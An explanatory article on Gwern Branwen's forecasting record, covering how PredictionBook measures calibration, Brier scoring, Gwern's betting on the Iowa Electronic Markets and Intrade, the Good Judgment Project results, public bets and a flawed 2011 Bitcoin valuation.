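# Gwern Branwen's forecasting record: PredictionBook, calibration and AI predictions

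## PredictionBook and the measurement of calibration

Gwern Branwen is the pseudonym of a writer and independent researcher who publishes at gwern.net. Gwern's best-known work on AI is "The Scaling Hypothesis", a 2020 essay arguing that neural networks become far more capable mainly through greater size, more data and more computing power. People who follow AI forecasts read Gwern's partly because of that essay and partly because Gwern has tracked how past predictions turned out, which few people who write about the future of AI have done. Since July 2010 Gwern has recorded thousands of predictions, each with a probability, on a public website called PredictionBook. Readers can consult this record when deciding whether to believe Gwern about AI, though many of the predictions are about other subjects, such as elections, films, the price of Bitcoin and Gwern's own habits. The essays listed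 in Gwern's *‘forecasting’ directory* also range widely, from Google's failed encyclopedia Knol to a work of Harry Potter fan fiction.

### How PredictionBook works

PredictionBook is a free site where users record predictions and how confident they are in each. Tricycle Developments, the firm that then hosted the discussion forum LessWrong, built it and first released it in 2008. Eliezer Yudkowsky announced it to LessWrong's readers in *Track your calibration* (14 October 2009). He expected users to find it difficult to think up good short-term predictions and to keep going when their results were discouraging, "as they probably will be".

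In the long essay *Prediction Markets*, the main account of the record, Gwern divides a prediction into a specification, a due date and a probability. PredictionBook users supply all three. The prediction can be about public affairs, such as whether coronavirus deaths in the Netherlands would pass 5,000 by the end of April, or private business, such as whether somebody will finish a task. The probability is a whole-number percentage from 0 to 100 inclusive. Gwern has explained that because there are no decimals, users take 100% to mean anything above about 99.5%.

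The user then decides whether other people can see the prediction. Jesse Galef's post *Calibrating our Confidence* explains that others can add their own probabilities to a public prediction. The page shows every estimate, even to people who have not yet given theirs. One LessWrong user complained that this made it hard to test themselves on the site, because seeing earlier estimates pulled their own guess towards them. Earlier estimates may therefore have influenced the ones Gwern added to other people's predictions. Gwern wrote most of the predictions in the record, which limits the problem.

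When a prediction's due date arrives, any user can mark it right or wrong. The pseudonymous forecaster niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, a study of some 44,000 PredictionBook forecasts, notes that this includes people who never gave an estimate on the question, and that the site requires no strict criteria for deciding the outcome. Metaculus, a forecasting site that opened in 2015, requires a written explanation of how each question will resolve and leaves the verdict to moderators. PredictionBook allows questions that no moderator could settle, such as niplav's example of whether a man called Matt will be happy that nobody can instantly "Rick roll" him any more (trick him into opening a Rick Astley music video).

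PredictionBook stores a "known on" date, when the user expected the answer, and a "judged on" date, when somebody entered it, and the two can be far apart. Users can also add estimates after the verdict. One early user would enter an estimate, with reasons attached, just before judging a prediction whose outcome was already known, because a comment made with the verdict did not appear on the page. The same user pointed out that anyone doing this could choose 0 or 100% and always be right. Other users pressed the judging button when they meant to submit an estimate. These problems probably matter little across several hundred predictions made in public under a single name, but nobody checks the entries independently, so the results depend on users' honesty and care.

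Finally, PredictionBook sorts a user's judged predictions (those marked right or wrong) into bands by stated probability and graphs the share in each band that came true. The bands begin at 50%, so the site inverts lower probabilities, graphing a 10% prediction that something will happen as a 90% prediction that it will not. The notes to the site's code, Bellroy's *PredictionBook*, describe the desired pattern, in which about 60% of the things a user is 60% sure of do happen, and 90% of the things the user is 90% sure of.

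### How many predictions there are

Gwern joined PredictionBook in July 2010. *Prediction Markets* gives two undated counts of Gwern's predictions. The earlier is "somewhere around 1000 predictions", with about 300 judged. The later is more than 1,628, with more than 383 judged, when the whole site held more than 4,258. If those totals count the same thing, Gwern made more than a third of the site's predictions, which fits Gwern's self-description as its principal user. A LessWrong comment by Gwern, probably from 2012, gives a total of 1,889 but not the number judged. Another comment gives more than 1,100 registered and at least 240 judged. This is hard to reconcile with 300 judged out of 1,000, so the early figures are best read as approximate.

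In each pair, the larger number is the predictions registered and the smaller is those that can be scored. The scorable share fell from roughly 30% to under 24% between the two snapshots because Gwern was adding predictions faster than existing ones were resolving. Some have due dates decades or centuries away, so the judged predictions skew towards questions that resolve quickly. Gwern's reputation is based on "thousands" of predictions, but the largest judged total Gwern has published is 383.

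The record must have grown since then, and a 2021 study may indicate how far. Charles Dillon, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, collected 47,548 predictions by 1,846 PredictionBook users on 14,033 questions with known outcomes. One user, whom Dillon does not name, made 4,301 of them. Gwern is the obvious guess, but it is only a guess. Even if it is right, the figure is not comparable with Gwern's own counts, because Dillon's data treat each revision of an estimate as a further prediction. LessWrong's page about the site gives undated totals of more than 8,374 prediction topics and 9,239 individual predictions judged, without breaking them down by user.

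Development of PredictionBook has since stopped. In July 2023, adam-binks told the site's maintainers about Fatebook, a newer tool for the same purpose (*Notice of related project*, 2023). The tool's announcement, *Fatebook*, describes it as "in many ways" a successor to PredictionBook, and users can transfer their old questions and scores to it. Bellroy archived PredictionBook's code on 10 January 2024, which made it read-only.

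### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events happen. A well-calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true 70% of the time, and the same holds at other probabilities. An overconfident forecaster states probabilities that are too extreme, so perhaps only 70% of their 90% predictions come true. An underconfident forecaster states probabilities that are not extreme enough, so perhaps 90% of their 70% predictions come true.

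A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. Gwern's example is someone who knows nothing about a set of yes-or-no questions, flips a coin to choose each answer, and states 50% confidence every time. That person will be right about half the time and is therefore perfectly calibrated, but is no help to anyone who wants to know the answers. Gwern still rates the coin-flipper above an equally ignorant person who answers with conviction, because the coin-flipper at least states their ignorance accurately. In Gwern's account, ignorant people who don't realise they are ignorant are overconfident, and knowledgeable people who don't realise how much they know are underconfident.

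The coin-flipper lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Suppose two forecasters judge the same twenty statements, ten of which turn out to be true. The first gives every statement 50%. The second gives 90% to ten statements, nine of which are true, and 10% to the other ten, one of which is true. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second is more useful to someone making a decision, because she gave the true statements an average probability of 82% and the false ones 18%, while the first gave both 50%.

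Some tests measure calibration and discrimination separately. The Good Judgment Project, the team that the psychologist Philip Tetlock led in a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, gave one to its volunteers, including Gwern. Its calibration score was the average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers, so zero was perfect and a positive number meant overconfidence. Its discrimination score was the average confidence on correct answers minus the average on incorrect ones. The calibration score is rather crude, because opposite errors cancel. Someone who is right 80% of the time both when saying 95% and when saying 65% can score a perfect zero, despite being overconfident in the first case and underconfident in the second. A graph that plots each confidence band separately, like PredictionBook's, shows both errors.

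The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one figure. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of predictions, pᵢ is the probability given to prediction i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A score of zero requires complete certainty and no mistakes, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

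If a forecaster makes ten predictions at 70% and seven come true, each success contributes (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each failure contributes 0.7² = 0.49. The total is 7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49 = 2.1, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.21. With ten predictions at 90%, of which nine come true, the total is 9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.9 and the score is 0.09. A commenter under *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, the forum version of Dillon's study, does the same calculation for 80% and gets 0.16. Calibration is perfect in all three cases, and the scores differ because the predictions differ in confidence. If the questions were equally hard, the forecaster who was right nine times in ten at 90% knew more than the other two.

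| Stated probability | Events that happened, out of ten | Brier score | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.25 | Perfect |
| 70% | 7 | 0.21 | Perfect |
| 90% | 9 | 0.09 | Perfect |
| 90% | 7 | 0.25 | Overconfident |
| 70% | 9 | 0.13 | Underconfident |

The fourth row deserves a second look. This forecaster is right seven times in ten, so plainly knows something, and yet scores no better than a person who says 50% to everything. A little algebra shows why. If events in some band happen with frequency q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

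q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the penalty for bad calibration. It is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster scores best by stating an honest probability, without exaggerating or hedging. The second term is the uncertainty that remains even with perfect calibration, and it shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1. In the fourth row, overconfidence adds 0.04 to the 0.21 that a calibrated forecast of 70% would have scored.

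Rethink Priorities' data give a rough idea of what counts as a good score on PredictionBook. The 615 users who made a single prediction averaged 0.245, barely better than always saying 50%. The 76 users with more than 100 predictions averaged 0.153. Dillon calculates that the second group would have scored 0.135 with the same stated probabilities and perfect calibration, so only a small part of its score came from misjudged confidence.

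These are loose yardsticks, because a Brier score depends heavily on which questions a person chooses to answer. Gwern once entered somebody else's prediction of a major earthquake along a particular line in Japan and gave it 100%, later explaining that "easy predictions are relaxing". Each such entry scores almost zero, which improves the average without demonstrating much skill. Differences between questions can even make the distant future look easier to predict than the near future. Dillon found an average score of 0.140 on predictions more than five years from resolution and 0.162 on those less than a year away. Dillon thinks one very plausible explanation is that forecasts on any single question do get worse with distance, but that differences between the questions, in difficulty or in other respects, outweigh this. Comparing two people's scores is most informative when both have answered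 the same questions at about the same time.

Luck also affects measured calibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent predictions at 70% will see exactly seven come true only about 27% of the time. When a LessWrong user with eight to eleven judged predictions in each band worried about being underconfident, Gwern replied that with so few predictions, the result could easily be luck. Gwern's own 383 predictions reduce the effect of luck but don't remove it. Spread evenly over six bands from 50% to 100%, they would put about 64 in each, and the standard error in the 70% band would be nearly six percentage points. Even if 76% of the predictions in that band came true, that would be only weak evidence of underconfidence. This calculation also assumes that the predictions are independent, but some PredictionBook users enter the same event several times with different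 due dates, so one surprise can settle several predictions at once.

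## From betting markets to written predictions: Gwern's method

Gwern bet on elections for several years before joining PredictionBook, and *Prediction Markets* begins with the case for such betting. A prediction market trades contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. A contract that pays $1 and costs 60 cents implies a roughly 60% chance of the event.

Gwern likes these markets partly because people will say things they wouldn't bet on. The essay quotes Immanuel Kant's observation that a man may be sure enough of something to stake one ducat on it but not ten. People can boast falsely in an argument without losing anything, but in a market they lose money to somebody who knew better. Gwern borrows the economist Alex Tabarrok's description of a bet as "a tax on bullshit".

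Bets don't always match beliefs. One LessWrong user pointed out to Gwern that a person might bet $100 at even odds on losing ten pounds in a month while thinking it unlikely, because having money at stake would help them lose the weight. Gwern also concedes that traders dislike risk and are unsure of their own estimates, so a market price may not match even their average belief.

The other attraction is that prices pool scattered knowledge. Gwern's example is an employee in a research department who can see that the prototypes aren't working well and that the company's sales forecast is too optimistic. She is unlikely to bet against the company's shares, because too many other things affect their price. A contract on next year's sales lets her profit from what she knows. Her trade pushes the contract's price in the right direction, and her managers can see that price.

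Prediction markets are usually zero-sum before fees, so one trader's gain is another's loss, and Gwern asks why anyone without a particular advantage should trade. People who know they are bad at predicting will stay away. The remaining traders are either good at it or wrongly think they are, and they can't tell which by introspection. Gwern's answer is to test one's calibration directly, which is why the essay on markets also discusses record-keeping.

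### How much to stake

Gwern sizes bets with the Kelly criterion, a formula for the share of one's money to stake if the aim is the fastest long-run growth:

share to stake = (b × p − (1 − p)) / b

Here p is the probability of winning and b is the profit per dollar staked if the bet wins. Suppose a contract on a president's re-election costs 50 cents and a trader thinks the true chance is 60%. Winning would double the stake, so b is 1. The formula gives (0.6 − 0.4)/1 = 0.2, so the trader should stake 20% of the account.

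The formula gives larger stakes when the odds are better. Gwern imagines buying a contract at 10% and expecting to sell it at 80%, a profit of seven times the stake, with a 60% chance of being right. The formula then gives a stake of 54% of the account, on a bet that fails four times in ten. Gwern warns that following the formula takes psychological toughness.

The formula also requires an accurate p, the chance of winning. Staking 20% of an account on each even-odds bet grows the account by about 2% per bet in the long run if the true chance of winning is 60%. If the true chance is only 50%, the same stake shrinks the account by about 2% per bet. An overconfident trader can therefore lose money by following the formula.

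### The Iowa and Intrade accounts

Gwern's first real-money market was the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small research exchange that was clearly legal in the United States and capped accounts at $500. Gwern deposited $20 in 2003. Few other people were trading. When the exchange accidentally revealed its mailing list in January 2008, Gwern counted 292 addresses for about ten markets.

In 2004 Gwern thought traders were far too hopeful about a Democratic victory and foolish to give George W. Bush less than a 40% chance of re-election. Gwern bought Bush shares and did well, but sold them in October, after the presidential debates, and bought John Kerry's. Bush won, and Gwern lost between $5 and $10, a quarter to half of the original stake. Gwern had profited from people who confused their hopes with a forecast, then made the same mistake while surrounded by neighbours in a liberal state who were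 sure Kerry would win.

The 2008 election went better. Gwern ruled out the other candidates and settled on John McCain, whose shares cost 5 to 15 cents, and Barack Obama, whose shares cost 30 to 40 cents. Both won their parties' nominations. The account finished at $38.

Gwern's published trading log makes this look a little less impressive. Gwern describes a gain of roughly 900% on McCain, but as far as the edited log shows, only five of the twenty McCain shares sold in May 2008 had cost 10 cents. The other fifteen came from complete sets of Republican contracts that Gwern bought from February onwards, when contracts on McCain's rivals were almost worthless. Those five 10-cent shares made about $4. Gwern also bought ten shares in a Republican presidential victory at 33 cents in June 2007, thinking it obvious that the market was underrating the party, and sold them at 51 cents the following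 February. The Republicans lost in November, after Gwern had sold. A trader can make money by anticipating other traders without being right about the event, so these returns are an imperfect measure of forecasting skill.

In 2010, Gwern moved to Intrade, a larger exchange in Ireland, with $200. The first trade was against Proposition 19, an unsuccessful California ballot measure to legalise marijuana. The market price implied a 49% chance that it would pass, while Gwern estimated about 30%. Gwern consulted the Kelly formula, which gives a stake of about 39% of the account for those figures, but staked around 20%. The price rose to 76% in early October. Gwern looked for a poll or other news that would explain the rise, found nothing, and kept the bet. By the end of the month the price was 26%, and Gwern closed the position with a profit of $25.83.

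The remaining positions made a total of $5.36 before fees. One was a bet that Sarah Palin would not win the 2012 Republican nomination. The market price implied an 18% chance that she would win, while Gwern estimated 10%. Gwern was right about that but also thought there was a 90% chance that Palin would announce a campaign, and she never did. Gwern didn't bet on the announcement because of a shortage of cash. Gwern tentatively concluded that outcomes that depend on many people are easier to judge than one person's decision.

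In January 2011 Intrade replaced its trading fees with a charge of $5 a month. On a $200 account this was 30% a year, and Gwern was confident of earning only 10 or 20%. Gwern closed the account and received $218.16, making slightly more than the expected $17 profit. Intrade shut down in March 2013, citing "financial irregularities", as Gandel reported in *why intrade failed* (2013). Gwern had published probabilities for its closure and later judged them far too optimistic.

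Gwern earned about $36 in total from the two accounts. The profit is evidence that he could sometimes spot a bad price, but most of it came from a few good trades, and much of it could have been luck.

### Why Gwern preferred a free register

Markets had other problems besides fees. In *1001 PredictionBook Nights*, the part of *Prediction Markets* about recording predictions, Gwern says that using markets had given too narrow an idea of what predictions are good for. Few markets had many traders, and most of those concerned subjects like US presidential elections. In the others, a few trades could leave a price at an absurd level. In October 2011, a LessWrong user found that Intrade's prices implied a 15% chance that Japan would announce a nuclear weapon by the end of 2012 and a 5% chance by the end of 2013. The later deadline includes the earlier one, so its probability can't be lower.

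Even busy markets tended to overprice long shots, by which Gwern means events with a chance of about 5% or less. Gwern's example is Ron Paul, a libertarian popular with technology enthusiasts, whose shares for the Republican nomination traded far above any realistic estimate of his chances. Other traders could have corrected the price by betting against him, but they had little reason to. A trader who sold a contract at 5 cents had to set aside the other 95 cents until it settled, and could earn only 5 cents. *InTrade fee structure discourages selling the tails?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, adds that Intrade charged winners a fee when a contract expired. Sellers of long shots usually paid this fee because they usually won.

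The bias has persisted since Intrade closed. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) studied more than 300,000 contracts on the US exchange Kalshi. Prices were informative and became more accurate as closing approached, but cheap contracts won far too rarely for their buyers to break even after fees. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) found that purchases below 10 cents on Polymarket, another large exchange, lost 19.3 cents per dollar. The loss falls to 6.3 cents if every contract counts equally, and becomes a gain of 4.1 cents if related contracts are first grouped by event. Gwern was therefore right that money spent on long shots tends to bring a loss, but a particular cheap contract isn't necessarily overpriced.

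Betting markets were even less suited to distant events. Intrade and the Iowa exchange usually paid no interest on deposits, so a trader could win a long bet and still earn less than a savings account would have paid. Selling a 5-cent contract that settles in twenty years earns about a quarter of one percent a year, even if the event is certain not to happen. PredictionBook users don't have to tie up any money, however distant the due date.

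Most questions had no betting market, and most still have none on real-money exchanges. Writing in the magazine Asterisk (2026), a former chief technology officer of Metaculus found that sports made up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading. He or she judged only 6,797 of about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket to be potentially useful. Users who want to write their own questions have to use a play-money site. On PredictionBook, Gwern could predict the plot of an unreleased *Evangelion* film, or guess whether a pill in a blinded self-experiment was Adderall or a placebo.

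The move gave up the financial penalty that had first made betting attractive. Gwern didn't think this mattered much for learning, and noted that play-money markets are about as accurate as real-money ones. The number of predictions mattered more. Long Bets, a site where the stakes go to charity, had collected only about twenty money bets in more than five years, and Gwern alone had entered ten times as many predictions on PredictionBook as Long Bets held in total. Gwern also continued to make a few personal bets.

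### What it costs to keep a record

Some predictions took Gwern a few seconds, but others took considerable research. Gwern justified the time as a learning experience and hoped other PredictionBook users would benefit from having so many questions ready to answer.

Gwern found it harder than expected to write predictions that someone else could mark right or wrong. "Most of my beliefs are not even falsifiable", Gwern writes, and those that seemed concrete often turned out to be vague. For example, during the 2011 US debt crisis many commentators predicted a downgrade of the government's credit rating without saying whether they meant by one agency, most of them or all of them.

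Gwern tests a prediction's wording by imagining an opponent with the opposite upbringing and politics, who is as suspicious of Gwern as Gwern is of the opponent. The wording should be so clear that the opponent would look ridiculous disputing the verdict. "Obama will be the next President" passes. "The globe will increase 1°F" does not, because the opponent can ask where, by when and according to whom. Gwern's improved version is that global temperatures will rise by at least 1.0°F on average according to the next report of the UN's climate panel. This version still omits the starting year, which an opponent could dispute.

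Gwern noticed no practical benefit from making predictions in daily life. In a randomised trial that Gwern cites, asking patients to predict whether they would accept a hepatitis B vaccine increased vaccination among those who saw the most obstacles to it. Gwern saw no similar effect on personal resolutions, but admits to not having tracked it carefully or recorded many routine tasks. The benefits Gwern reports are intellectual and, by Gwern's own account, subjective impressions, such as being less able to claim afterwards to have known something all along.

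### Setting the probability

Gwern chooses a probability using a set of rules partly drawn from Scott Alexander's *Techniques for probability estimates*, a 2011 LessWrong post. *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)*, a later post that links to both Gwern's rules and Alexander's post, tentatively claims that a fairly small set of such tools can improve a novice's forecasts. Most of the predictions Gwern uses as examples have since come due. Gwern chose them to explain the rules, so their outcomes are not a fair sample of the forecasting record, but some of them do test the reasoning.

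Every estimate should start from a base rate, meaning how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. Gwern applies this to a prediction that there would be a level-7 nuclear accident, the most serious grade on the international scale, by the end of 2020. Chernobyl and the Fukushima disaster of 2011 were the only two such accidents in about 40 years, which is one every 20 years, or 5% a year. Over nine years, that gives a probability of 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%, whereas many people would instinctively have said 50% or 60% soon after Fukushima. Gwern rounds the 37% to about 40% and treats it as a starting point, to be lowered for safety improvements and the closure of old plants, and raised for the ageing of those still running.

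No level-7 accident happened by the end of 2020, and none has happened since. That doesn't show 40% was unreasonable, but the estimate seems too high because the count includes Fukushima, the accident that prompted the question, and people are most likely to ask about disasters just after one. Without Fukushima, the same method gives about 20%. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will there be a major nuclear accident before 2030?* (2021) put the chance at 10% for another nine-year period, although "major" need not mean level 7.

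Gwern guards against a badly chosen base rate by trying several. To predict whether North Korea will test a nuclear weapon within a year, Gwern would look at the past year, the past decade and the past two decades, and at how often nuclear powers test weapons in general. Base rates can still mislead when something unusual happens. Gwern gave a 5% chance that the ratings agency Standard & Poor's would downgrade US government debt in 2011, and it did so that August. The evidence for using base rates in personal predictions is rather weak. In one experiment that Gwern cites, people who considered how often things had happened to them in the past predicted 72% of events correctly, compared with 66% for those who considered how often things happen to people in general and 69% for those given no instructions. Neither group's difference from the uninstructed group was statistically significant.

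Gwern also asks what a prediction implies about the present. In November 2011 Gwern gave a 3% chance to the claim that by 2025 there would be a confirmed case of someone living to 130, but the number seemed wrong. Anyone turning 130 in 2025 had to be about 116 already, and the oldest known person, Besse Cooper, was 115. The prediction therefore had almost no chance from the start, whatever medicine achieved in the meantime. It failed, and in December 2026 the oldest living person is 117.

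Gwern used the same check to reject a 2010 prediction that, within ten years, parents would use genetic manipulation or embryo selection to raise the expected intelligence of at least half of Chinese babies. This would require hundreds of thousands of trained staff to treat at least nine million pregnancies a year. Doctors take years to train, so such a programme would already have had to be growing quickly in 2010. Gwern could find no sign of one, and none existed in 2020.

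When an outcome depends on several steps, Gwern estimates the probability of each and multiplies them. In 2012 somebody on PredictionBook gave an 80% chance to a scenario in which Obama won re-election, and Hillary Clinton then brokered a two-state peace between Israel and Palestine and won the presidency in 2016 because of it. Gwern counts six separate events. For all six to have an 80% chance of happening, their probabilities would have to average more than 96%, each given that the earlier events had happened. Obama won and Clinton became the Democratic nominee, but there was no peace deal and she lost the election.

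Gwern's own estimate for Clinton shows how the method can go wrong in the other direction. Gwern considered only whether she would become president in 2016, and listed the steps as leaving her post as secretary of state, announcing a campaign, winning the nomination and winning the election. Gwern started from even odds for a nominee and worked down to "perhaps a few percent". If the figure was 3% and the last step had even odds, the first three steps, which all happened, had only a 6% chance together. One case can't prove that 6% was too low, but it seems low for a serving secretary of state who had nearly won the nomination in 2008.

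Gwern recognises that anybody can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and leaving a little doubt at each. If each step is 99% likely, the combined probability is about 61% for fifty steps and 37% for a hundred. Gwern quotes Steven Kaas's joke that since walking requires dozens of muscles to work together, anyone who thinks they can walk is committing a fallacy. The rule also assumes that every step is necessary, so it gives too low an answer if there is another route to the same result. Gwern has found a variant of the rule useful for thinking about when advanced AI might arrive.

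Listing all the alternatives and making their probabilities add up to 100% also helps to catch estimates that seem modest separately but are too high together. Suppose somebody asks about an Israeli air strike on Iran, then Israeli covert action, then an American air strike. Answers of 15%, 5% and 15% add up to a 35% chance of an attack, when no prediction market at the time gave anything close to that. Gwern would first set the chance of no attack, perhaps at 80% or more, and divide the rest. The example has no due date, so nobody can score it or say whether the American bombing of Iran in June 2025, more than a decade later, should count.

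People find it hard to notice which alternatives are missing from a list. Gwern cites an experiment in which experienced mechanics estimated the probabilities of different causes of a car failing to start. Some saw a full diagram of seven types of cause, and others saw one with three types removed. The second group should have moved all the probability of the removed causes to "other problems", but moved only about half of it. Non-mechanics did much worse.

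The last check is for wishful thinking. Gwern asks whether a prediction is politically appealing, whether everyone around the forecaster takes it for granted, and whether events will move as fast as it requires. These questions closely fit the Kerry mistake. Gwern also suggests shifting an estimate slightly against whichever side of a dispute sounds less rational, such as from a market price of 50% for Donald Trump to 55% if his opponents seem unhinged. This advice is riskier, because partisans tend to find the other side unhinged, and a biased forecaster could use it to justify the bias.

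Sympathy can distort an estimate as easily as politics can. Gwern's main example of personal over-optimism is a prediction about a LessWrong user who was trying to put his life in order. The prediction was meant to hold for five years and failed after one month. Past cases gave little reason for hope, and other forecasters had said so. Gwern thinks the estimate would probably have been 10 or 20% if the same resolution had been about something like alcohol or smoking.

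## How accurate the recorded predictions have been

Gwern has published very little about how the PredictionBook predictions turned out. In *Prediction Markets*, Gwern reports being "rather underconfident" after about 300 predictions had been judged. Gwern writes in a later passage that Gwern seemed at first to be overconfident on predictions of 95% or more and underconfident on those between 60% and 90%. Gwern thinks this lesson has sunk in, but expected the recorded calibration at the extremes to take many more predictions to recover.

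Gwern describes these results only in words. He gives neither the share of predictions that came true in each band nor an overall Brier score, so a reader can't tell whether the 70% predictions came true 75% of the time or 90%.

If the 383 judged predictions were spread evenly across the bands, each band would hold about 64, and the 70% band would have a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. The finding about the middle range is firmer because it covers four bands, which together would hold about 255 predictions and have a standard error of 2.6 points. If those predictions came true ten points more often than Gwern expected, luck would be an unlikely explanation. The finding about the top band is less certain. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 64 predictions at 95% should expect about three misses, but has a 10% chance of six or more, which would look like overconfidence.

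Underconfidence would make Gwern unusual among PredictionBook users, since few of the individuals Dillon could assess in his study of the site's forecasts were underconfident. Dillon measured a group's overconfidence by how far its predictions would have to move towards 50% to get the best possible Brier score. This was 48% of the way for people who had made a single prediction and 5.6% for those who had made more than 100.

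Making a lot of predictions doesn't guarantee improvement. The active users in Dillon's analysis had an average Brier score of 0.153 on their first 50 predictions and 0.156 on their last 50. They improved slightly compared with other people answering the same questions, so the later questions may have been harder.

The researcher Katja Grace provides another comparison in *Calibration of a thousand predictions*. On 630 predictions that were mostly not about her own behaviour, her stated probabilities differed from the results by an average of 2.95 percentage points across eleven bands. She says she more or less pulled the numbers out of thin air. Adding 370 predictions about her own behaviour raised the average error to 6.25 points. Gwern similarly admits to being weak "in areas close to me". Grace also checked the few PredictionBook users she could find with more than 1,000 predictions and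 thought they were not much worse than her. She doesn't name them, but Gwern was probably one.

### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project is a better test of Branwen's accuracy than PredictionBook because other people wrote the questions and decided the answers. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) explains that the competing research groups forecast the same events, a few weeks to several months ahead, and that the forecasts were judged by criteria set in advance.

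On joining the Good Judgment Project in 2011, Gwern took a test of 35 true-or-false questions about world affairs. According to the project's *Survey Results*, Gwern got 86% right with an average confidence of 74%. That gives a calibration score of −12 points, which is clear underconfidence, while the average volunteer was overconfident by 3 points. Gwern's discrimination score was also better than average, at 16 points against 10. With only 35 questions, the standard error on the 86% is about six points, so the 12-point gap is roughly twice what luck would usually produce. On a calibration test in the second season, Gwern scored −3, or slight underconfidence, with a discrimination score of 4.48. Gwern may have become better calibrated, but the questions may also have been different.

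The tournament results were uneven.

| Season | Gwern's rank | Position in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28th of 204 | Top 14% |
| 2 | 184th of 245 | Bottom 25% |
| 3 | Gwern saw no result | Unknown |
| 4 | 41st of 343 | Top 12% |

In the first season, Gwern accidentally bet that Robert Mugabe, then president of Zimbabwe, would lose power within a month. Gwern also lost $200 of the project's play money on a question about a "lethal confrontation" in the seas off China. The tournament's sponsors resolved it as "yes" after a Chinese fishing captain killed a South Korean coast guard officer. The project said many of its best forecasters lost on the same question.

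In a LessWrong comment, Gwern gave the year's result as 50th of 206, which would be the top 24%. The essay's figure is probably more reliable, since Gwern appears to have copied it from the project's message. The comment may refer to an earlier version of the rankings.

The project then moved Gwern to a prediction market whose interface Gwern found so bad that "all the fun is gone". Gwern spent the initial allotment of play money and largely lost interest, but returned for some trades when the project added software that could trade automatically on a stated probability. Gwern blames the poor result on this disengagement. That explanation is plausible, but excluding a bad season because of it would make Gwern's record look better than it is.

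Even with the bad season included, the ranks are decent evidence of skill. If ranks were random, a forecaster would have about a 5% chance of finishing in the top 14% at least twice in three seasons. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019) also lists past performance in the same broad domain first among the factors associated with successful forecasting, which would be odd if rankings were mostly luck.

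Gwern was still well short of the project's best forecasters. Longterm Wiki's *The First Championship Season* describes the project's "superforecasters" as the top 2%, which in groups the size of Gwern's would mean finishing about fourth or better in the first season and about seventh or better in the last. Gwern's ranks are relative only to people in the same experimental group, who forecast under the same conditions. The project put its superforecasters into their own teams after the first season, so the 343 people in Gwern's last group probably didn't include the strongest forecasters.

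### Public bets

*Prediction Markets* lists 21 personal bets, including offers that nobody accepted. Opponents accepted five of the 19 that weren't about AI, of which Gwern won three and lost two.

The wins are less impressive than they sound because Gwern usually backed a heavy favourite. In 2012, Gwern staked $100 against $5 from Eliezer Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction would not win the Hugo Award for best novel by 2017. Gwern gave it a 5% chance of winning, which implies an average loss of 25 cents on the bet, so either Gwern's true estimate was lower or Gwern wasn't betting for the money. Gwern also won a $100 bet that the statistician Cosma Shalizi does not believe that P = NP, a conjecture in computer science, but didn't make the loser pay. The third win was a bet in October 2013 that Bitcoin would not fall to $50 by December.

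Gwern lost $10 in one bet to someone who could prove that he had taken an economics course. In the other losing bet, Gwern gave a 17% chance that Donald Trump would no longer be president at the start of 2019, and staked about 0.018 bitcoins to win 0.1. Those odds favoured Gwern if the chance was above about 15%. Trump stayed in office, but Gwern considers the estimate better than the opponent's because the betting site PredictIt usually put the chance of an early exit above 20%. The market price is also a forecast, so it can't show who was right.

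Gwern lists eight wins and two losses among the ten unaccepted offers that have results. Gwern made four of these offers publicly in October 2013, after the police closed Silk Road, a website for buying illegal drugs. Each was a bet that one of two competitors, Sheep Marketplace or BlackMarket Reloaded, would shut down within six months or within a year, and Gwern gave probabilities between 35% and 50%. Gwern's table lists the six-month bet on Sheep as a loss, but this seems to be a mistake, since Sheep closed about a month after the offer. If so, all four events happened, but they are only slight evidence of underconfidence because they concern just two similar websites.

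Another row, on whether a dying woman's appeal for donations was genuine, is hard to interpret. Gwern lists a 90% probability that it was "not a scam", but also a position against that claim and a loss. Either the probability refers to the opposite claim or one of the entries is wrong.

### Bitcoin and very small probabilities

In 2011, when a bitcoin cost about a dollar, Gwern estimated a 0 to 0.1% chance that Bitcoin would eventually replace a fair-sized national currency. Gwern took the midpoint, 0.05%, and thought a bitcoin would be worth at least $10,000 if this happened. Gwern then halved that value to $5,000 to be cautious and concluded that a bitcoin was worth $25.

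The arithmetic is wrong, because a 0.05% chance of $5,000 is worth $2.50. By June the price had reached about $26, and Gwern wondered whether to sell. Gwern reasoned that Bitcoin's success should raise the probability a little, perhaps to 0.07%, which would make a bitcoin worth $35. This figure is also ten times too high and should be $3.50.

At first the mistake made no difference, since the correct value of $2.50 was still more than the price. But in June, Gwern's own probabilities implied selling at $26, while the miscalculated value implied holding. By late November the price had fallen to $2.35, very close to the correct value.

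Over the longer run, the low probability was the more serious problem. Bitcoin still hasn't replaced a national currency, the event to which Gwern gave 0.05%, but it passed $10,000 in 2017 and $100,000 in 2024. Gwern's valuation was far too low because it left out the possibility that Bitcoin would become extremely valuable as something people hold and trade. Gwern had written that Bitcoin was generally expected either to triumph or to fail, and that it would be strange for it to settle as an alternative currency for only part of the internet. Elsewhere in the essay, Gwern warns against overlooking alternatives in this way.

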